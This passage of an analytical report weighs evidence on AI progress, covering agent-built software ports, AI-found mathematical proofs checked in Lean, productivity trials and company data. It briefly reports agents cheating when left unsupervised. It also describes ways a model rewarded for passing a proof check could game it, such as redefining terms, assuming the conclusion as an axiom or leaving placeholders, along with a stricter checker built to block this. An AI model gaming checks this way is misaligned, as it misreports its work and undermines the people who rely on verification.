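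An error message usually points to the fault, and running the program again shows whether a repair worked. At one stage of the Bun port, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner could divide them among dozens of agents because each was a small job with a clear end. In research, a reviewer's complaint that a study uses the wrong data may require the researcher to start again, and no quick test shows whether the new plan is better. The research agents also gave the most serious complaints roughly the same weight as minor ones.

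Other projects in Kapoor and colleagues' survey fit this explanation. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular web framework, for about $1,100, and he too had existing tests to work from. Anthropic's C compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests, but the programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Human guidance also matters. When agents tried to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer, those left alone cheated, while Claude Code succeeded with a person guiding it.

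Much of the disagreement about AI research therefore depends on how closely that research resembles the Bun port. Optimists can point out that many research goals, such as faster training, have a metric to improve. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. AI as Normal Technology expects agents to improve efficiency quickly, but argues that the slowest part of the work will limit overall progress. If agents did half of the work 100 times faster and the other half took as long as before, the work as a whole would be only about twice as fast.

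This argument's weak point is the assumption that its two halves are separate. A company that can test ideas much more cheaply may need less judgement about which ideas to test. That would help least where experiments need a lot of computing power, because agents can't make the computing cheap.

### What one project can prove

One success shows that a task is possible, but not how often attempts at it succeed. The Bun port shows that AI agents can translate half a million lines of working code, at least with good tests, an expert in charge and a large budget. If only 5% of such attempts worked, 14 independent teams would still have a better than even chance of producing at least one success, and the public might hear only about that one.

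Sumner's attempt was at least public before he knew the result. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* quotes his reply to critics who had noticed the unfinished code on 5 May: "There's a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely." He merged it nine days later. That early publicity makes it less likely that the port was the best of many secret attempts at Bun, but provides no information about ports that other teams abandoned.

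Two failures are also too few to establish a success rate. Agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. At the 95% confidence level, the two rejections rule out only success rates above roughly 78%. The logs strengthen the case that agents can't yet do this work, because similar mistakes appeared in every run, but the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* claims more than two papers can support.

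A single project also can't show how fast agents are improving. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models, but the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. They could account for this by also running an older model on each new question with the same budget.

### A checklist for project reports

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what ability they are testing, record every human intervention, publish the logs, watch the agent in real time, rehearse beforehand and report the cost. A reader can check a published case with similar questions:

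- What ability did the project test, and do the claims go beyond it?
- Who or what decided that it had succeeded?
- What did people prepare in advance, and when did they step in?
- How many attempts were there, including rehearsals and abandoned runs?
- What did it cost, including people's time?
- Can outsiders inspect the log and the finished product?
- What faults did users or experts find later?

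Google's $900 operating system does badly on this list because so little about it is public. The Bun port does much better because its code is public, outsiders use it, and Sumner described the false starts and the faults found later. But he didn't give a full count of the hours he and his colleagues spent on it, which another company would need to budget for a similar port.

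## Claims of scientific and mathematical discovery

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published papers containing the solutions. Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and he hadn't known of these papers, so GPT-5's search was useful even though it solved none of the problems.

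Seven months later OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. This time Bloom was impressed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the AI solutions to this and two other well-known problems a "watershed moment". OpenAI staff had announced the false result and the real one with similar confidence, so readers need other ways to tell such claims apart. Three of the questions for long agent projects apply here too: what people contributed, how many attempts failed and what the work cost. A claim of discovery raises four more:

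- Is the result correct?
- Is it new?
- Who chose the problem, and why that one?
- Do independent experts think it matters?

The October 2025 claim failed because the results weren't new, but novelty is sometimes harder to judge. A model may reproduce a published proof or combine known techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved early on also mattered little. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and the solutions were simple variations on well-known methods.

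### A test with a denominator

Companies announce their successes and rarely their failures, so the public can't work out a success rate. The mathematician Terence Tao made this complaint in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom designed a test to address this problem. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and chose only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help or internet access. It had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check.

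GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

A score of two against zero could easily be luck on its own, but Epoch gave Astra more attempts. It solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300. Each of the other four models had failed once on each problem. If each of those eight attempts had had a 50% chance of success, the chance of all eight failing would have been 1 in 256. Astra could therefore solve two problems that the older models probably couldn't.

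With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded.

One of the extra solutions settled the oldest problem on Bloom's site, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest member can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had reached a fraction of about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that no fixed fraction works. It first did so in the official run, but the solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so Epoch left it out of the score.

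The test probably understates mathematical ability, because a model may find a good argument and then fail to write it in a form that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance result as an example. The original proof was 18 pages long, but the computer-checkable version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite. The First Proof project accepts ordinary written proofs and has expert referees grade them. In its second round, seven of ten problems received a passing proof from at least one of four AI systems. Those problems were probably easier than the test's, since mathematicians had already solved them with short, unpublished proofs.

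In September Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs in mathematics were "real but still fairly uncommon". Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release. These solutions are compatible with the earlier 3% score because OpenAI didn't follow Epoch's budget or rules. But anyone who took that score as a measure of what AI companies could do with unreleased models and more money would have been badly wrong within two months.

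### What a proof assistant guarantees

Epoch's test relied on Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013. A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a special language. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains its appeal to mathematicians, who otherwise have to recheck long proofs by hand and may find that a small error has ruined months of work.

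A user writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. If every step passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and the author's bias doesn't affect it.

An AI system rewarded for passing the check may still look for ways around it. It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, add the conclusion as an extra axiom, or mark a missing step with a placeholder. Epoch therefore used a stricter checker, Comparator, which compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

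Lean can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Even if every Lean proof is correct, people still have to decide which question Erdős was asking. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so experts can check it by reading it and the definitions it uses.

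### Three claims from 2026

The claims that attracted most attention in autumn 2026 had reached different stages by early December:

| Claim | Announcement | Computer check | Expert review | Formal acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, 8 September | OpenAI reported a Lean proof | Mathematicians think it correct but hard to learn from | No prize awarded, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it |
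| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, 6 October | Lean proofs for many of them | Differs from paper to paper | A matter for journals, one paper at a time |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, 20 November | Several outside groups confirmed it | Statement and proof certified, argument not yet understood | Prize decision still open |

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, as one of its Millennium Prizes, for settling whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had proved that such a breakdown is possible. Quanta Magazine published *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) the same day. Stan was more cautious in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026), also published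 that day, and pointed out that OpenAI had announced its result on a call with reporters, while rival mathematicians had published Lean files for theirs.

The rivals were Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that the two had solved a related problem. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluids. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens, which would cost about $3.3 million at an assumed price of $25 per million.

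OpenAI chose a problem that was already close to being solved. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. Buckmaster went further and said that OpenAI had used the same approach that he and Alpöge were following with AI tools, including OpenAI's own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Others suspect that OpenAI drew on unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with those tools. OpenAI has denied all such allegations, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

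This dispute affects what the proof shows about AI, but not whether the proof is correct. If the agents found the route themselves, they were highly inventive. If they had it from the start, they completed a very hard programme of work in four days, which is still remarkable but shows a different ability. OpenAI could help settle the question by letting outsiders examine the agents' logs and instructions.

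Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians interviewed by NPR believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research and thinks a serious rewrite could make the paper valuable. Researchers wanted a solution largely because it might bring new methods, which could improve models of turbulence, and an answer alone doesn't provide those methods. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group on reviewing and sharing results, but gave the group no say over how fast the company pursues them.

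### The October manuscripts

OpenAI next published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports the company's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A count of 722 discoveries therefore combines computer-checked results with results that may be wrong.

The solutions to problems on Bloom's list are the easiest to assess because Bloom had judged those problems important before OpenAI published its answers, and Epoch links to the Lean proofs and papers. But, as Tao complained, readers can't calculate a success rate when a company reports 722 results without saying how many problems its model attempted.

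Reviewing the rest will take a lot of expert time. First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 submissions, with two or three per submission. At two referees per paper, OpenAI's release would require 1,444 reviews. Lean can remove most of the work of checking correctness, but referees still have to judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether readers can follow it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

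The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is one half. If true, it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as a paper, so outsiders could start checking it immediately.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran the whole proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files passed, that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors. A day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, also confirmed the proof. Their statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm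 Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The organisations used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. According to Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three other checks by mathematicians.

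The formal statement is also trustworthy, because other mathematicians had written it long before. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding the hypothesis to Mathlib. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's version, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have made the problem easier by rewording it. Fewer people have examined the wording of a broader version, for functions called Dirichlet L-functions, because Rubinstein's check covers both versions but the joint statement covers only the original hypothesis.

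Nobody yet fully understands the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI systems, but it rests on 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove outright. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, said that because the proof had passed the computer's check, it would very likely satisfy him too, but that he still had to work to understand it. A correct but unreadable proof is more useful for the Riemann hypothesis than for Navier–Stokes, because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that the hypothesis or its broader version is true. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a valid proof immediately confirms those theorems.

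Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before a prize is awarded. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", and by 2 December Clay hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the money. That decision concerns credit and procedure, so the delay is no reason to doubt the proof.

The human contribution was substantial but is hard to measure. Alpöge, an expert, steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. They worked on it for six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. A complete record of their exchanges would show how much depended on his direction and whether a less expert user could have achieved the same result.

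Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes at least one earlier attempt, in which an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a known result about what fraction of the zeros obey it. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* rightly corrected people who had exaggerated that result, and added that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. Both statements were reasonable in August, but neither would have been a safe basis for predicting what happened in November.

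### The enzyme system

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

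In the Navier–Stokes dispute, both sides can check the same proof while they argue over who deserves credit. A claim about an enzyme depends on laboratory evidence, which other groups have to examine and, where necessary, repeat. Even if the enzymes work exactly as Anthropic says, that doesn't show who worked this out. If Claude already had the Copenhagen findings, a model that was only good at summarising them might have produced much the same result. The announcement would then be very weak evidence that Claude can make discoveries.

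The group's objection doesn't prove that Claude copied its work either, because typing findings into a chatbot doesn't necessarily make them available to the model in other conversations. To settle the matter, outsiders would need dated records of what the group shared, a list of the material Claude had when it produced the result, and an account of what Claude added. Until those are available, the enzyme system is weak evidence for either side of the dispute about AI progress.

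### What follows for other kinds of work

The mathematical results refute some confident predictions. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast this kind of progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Surveyed AI researchers had typically expected it to come decades later. Todd himself had thought models might be good at hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, but struggle to produce new insights. This was a reasonable worry about every mathematics benchmark, but models have since solved open problems, which largely resolves it within mathematics.

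Sceptics can reply that mathematics, like the Bun port, has automatic checks that much other work lacks. Astra proved one of Bloom's problems in only one of three attempts, but the two failures did no harm because Lean accepted neither. If an AI system confidently gave a biologist three proposals and only one was right, the biologist might have to spend months in the laboratory finding out which.

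This reply is right about other fields, but it can make the mathematics sound too mechanical. Lean only checks proofs that have already been written, and mathematicians had 95 years to look for a counterexample to Erdős's 1931 conjecture. Bloom expected solutions to most of the problems on his list to contain important new ideas. He and other mathematicians have only begun to examine whether Astra's solutions do.

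People also chose all the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. If an AI system posed a question and persuaded mathematicians to work on it, that would be evidence of an ability that none of these tests measured. In laboratory science, the most informative result would be an independent laboratory confirming a model's prediction that the AI company had published in advance, along with everything the model had been given.

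## Trials and field studies of people working with AI

Experts steered both the Bun port and the Riemann proof, and nobody knows how far they would have got without AI. The same uncertainty affects claims about ordinary work. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and without one, so measuring it requires a good estimate of what they would have achieved without AI.

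Benchmarks can't show how much AI changes people's work, because they test AI systems without people. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is little better, because keen users differ from others to begin with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the first programmers to adopt AI tools had already been producing far more than their colleagues. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or which tasks it may be used for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except access to AI, so a clear difference in their results is probably due to AI.

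### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which ran from February to June 2025. It involved 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature software projects. The programmers chose real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

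Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think that AI was little help to people who knew their projects so well, and that it performed poorly because the projects were large and had unwritten rules. They warned that the result might not hold for unfamiliar code, small new projects or later models.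 The models are now far out of date, and so is the 19% figure, but the study is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It reported these changes in the time per task, where a minus sign means that AI saved time:

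| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later result is clearly different from zero, but the evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. If the estimates for the original group and the returning programmers are independent, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. The comparison is still rough because only ten of the original 16 programmers returned, and they worked on different tasks.

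METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and two hours with AI.

Suppose a programmer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. But if the programmer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, it will show no saving.

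METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the time saved. The refusals don't show by how much, because METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, and because people may prefer AI for making work easier, even if it isn't faster. Some programmers worked on something else while their agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving people fixed tasks so that they can't choose which ones to submit.

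### Novices in a biology laboratory

Companies and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with little laboratory experience on tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance.

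The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that AI had no effect. There were only nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than the rates they observed. At the low rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

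A combined analysis of all five laboratory tasks, which was not planned in advance, estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by a quarter or raised it to 2.6 times what it would have been. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold effect on such tasks, but weak evidence against a moderate one. There were also signs of a benefit in the cell-growing task, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

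These results apply to mid-2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the study. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which newer models may get right, but progress may be slower in teaching physical skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

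### Feeling faster and producing more

The programmers overestimated how much AI helped them, whereas the novices who used it underestimated its help. These novices lost confidence in AI's help between the second and eighth weeks, although they were probably getting further than the novices without it. Over the same period, the novices without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

Surveys have to rely on workers' own impressions. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast. METR also asked three different questions about the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

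AI's effect on the speed of work can differ from its effect on the value of that work, because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends four days of a week on ordinary work and one day using AI to build a chart tool that would have taken six days by hand. The researcher has done ten days' work in five, which is twice as fast. But if the tool is worth no more than another day of ordinary work, AI hasn't increased the value of the week.

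METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long, which METR treats as a rough upper limit on the true uplift. Epoch AI says the same of its own estimates of time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

The programmers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a reported threefold speed-up to twofold, so it couldn't account for the whole gain. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and keen users may have been more likely to do so. METR also looked closely at seven people who answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. It could examine the published work of two of them, and was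 confident that both had exaggerated.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In field studies, researchers observe people in their ordinary jobs over longer periods. In one such study, He and colleagues examined a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and it is merged when it becomes part of the main program. Their records covered 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

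Output per active programmer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they adopted AI, then adjusted for changes in output among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a programmer's output rose by 40% and those colleagues' output rose by 10%, a rise of about 27% would be attributed to AI. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer began using AI and continued to grow with use.

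This is good evidence that AI raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Programmers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and productive people may simply use it more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also couldn't tell how much of the growth came from practice and how much from better models.

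The target based on pull requests doesn't seem to have led people to split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. The increase was 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. He et al. see this difference as consistent with the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, which covered only large, mature projects.

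The extra code put pressure on reviewers. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automatic review took over much of the work. The company didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but some faults take longer to appear.

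The company placed no limits on spending on AI tools and was keen to use them, so He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry. They estimate that even there, programmers needed about nine months of use to double their output. They compare this delay to the spread of computers between the 1970s and 1990s, when firms benefited only after reorganising work and training staff.

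### From code to releases to users

Extra code has value only if it leads to software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They matched each programmer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

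| Measure of output | With AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears before release. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI and human effort complement each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for missing human effort. With equal weights on the two inputs, which is a simplification, one stage of such a model looks like this:

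Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the stage's output, A is the code arriving from the previous stage, and H is human effort, such as review. All three start at 1. If AI doubles A while H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by only 26%. Y could rise further only if people put in more effort at this stage or AI took over some of their work.

Counting releases can also miss improvements within a release. The Bun port produced about a million lines of new code but appeared in a single major version. A 30% rise in releases could therefore understate the rise in useful work.

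Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. According to MIT Sloan, downloads and user reviews show no matching increase. A growing share of new apps don't reach even a modest audience. Either many of them are poor or people haven't discovered them yet, and the data can't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where many of the gains may be.

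### Slow adoption and small economic effects

National figures show steady growth in AI use from a fairly low level. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports Census Bureau data in which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a survey in which 21% of US workers said in late 2025 that at least some of their work was done with AI, up from 16% a year earlier.

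If few people use AI agents, their small effect on the economy is weak evidence of how useful they are to the people who do. Sceptics often treat small economic effects as a sign that AI isn't very capable. A column in Business Standard argues that AI "is over-promising and has under-arrived", and cites a PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% of 1,260 researchers had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run code. Both surveys predate mid-2026, and use may have risen since.

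Slow adoption is a good explanation for weak results across the whole economy, but it can't explain weak results among people who already use AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. That figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, which may have grown at some of those firms.

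The programmers in Demirer and colleagues' data had already adopted AI, but most of their gain was lost before release. Part of the reason may be that AI isn't yet reliable enough to do the later stages alone. If so, the bottleneck is evidence about AI's capability as well as about organisations. But it is only weak evidence against rapid improvement, because a model can get much better at writing code before anyone trusts it to decide what to release.

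Employment figures are also hard to interpret. A Federal Reserve paper finds that annual growth in employment among coders is about 3 percent lower than it was before ChatGPT. In an August 2026 update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This could be because AI can already do many junior tasks, or because employers expect AI to improve and so hire fewer juniors, so it doesn't show what present systems can do.

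### What large revenues show

Optimists point to customers' spending on AI. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who said that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion, only weeks after another report had put it at just over $40 billion. Such a fast jump suggests that the two reports may have measured different things.

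Customers can spend on AI tools before they see any benefit, though they would be unlikely to spend this much on tools they found useless. The programmers in METR's first trial would have had reason to pay for AI because they believed it was saving them time. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code per programmer rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while output per programmer rose about 1.7-fold.

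Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of a programmer. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first trial, $856 buys less than six hours of work, so the tool pays for itself if it saves about 4% of a working month. About six million programmers spending at that rate would produce $65 billion a year. Revenue on this scale is therefore compatible with either a large uplift or a very modest one.

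## Data from inside AI companies

The heaviest users of AI agents work at the companies that make them. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day, nearly three times what a programmer at He and colleagues' company spent on Claude Code in a month.

These companies also hold the best evidence on AI research acceleration, the factor by which the use of AI speeds up the development of further AI. They can test models that nobody else can use. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The companies also know how much computing power each experiment used and which ideas went into each model. Most of this information is commercially valuable, so they publish only what they choose to.

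OpenAI divides its own data into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include agents, computing power and staff time. The process is the research itself, which a company can measure by the tasks its agents complete. Outputs are better models. A rise in one doesn't guarantee a rise in the next, because agents can run without completing any tasks, and completed tasks may not lead to a better model.

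### Spending on agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the value of its researchers' daily agent use at the prices it charges customers:

| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the daily running time of agents also rose, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

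None of these figures measures results. An agent stuck in a loop logs as many hours as one that is solving a problem. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not be the main reason for the increase.

A change in researchers' habits is better evidence that agents are useful. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

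### Tasks that agents finish alone

According to OpenAI's November update, agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differ greatly by kind of work:

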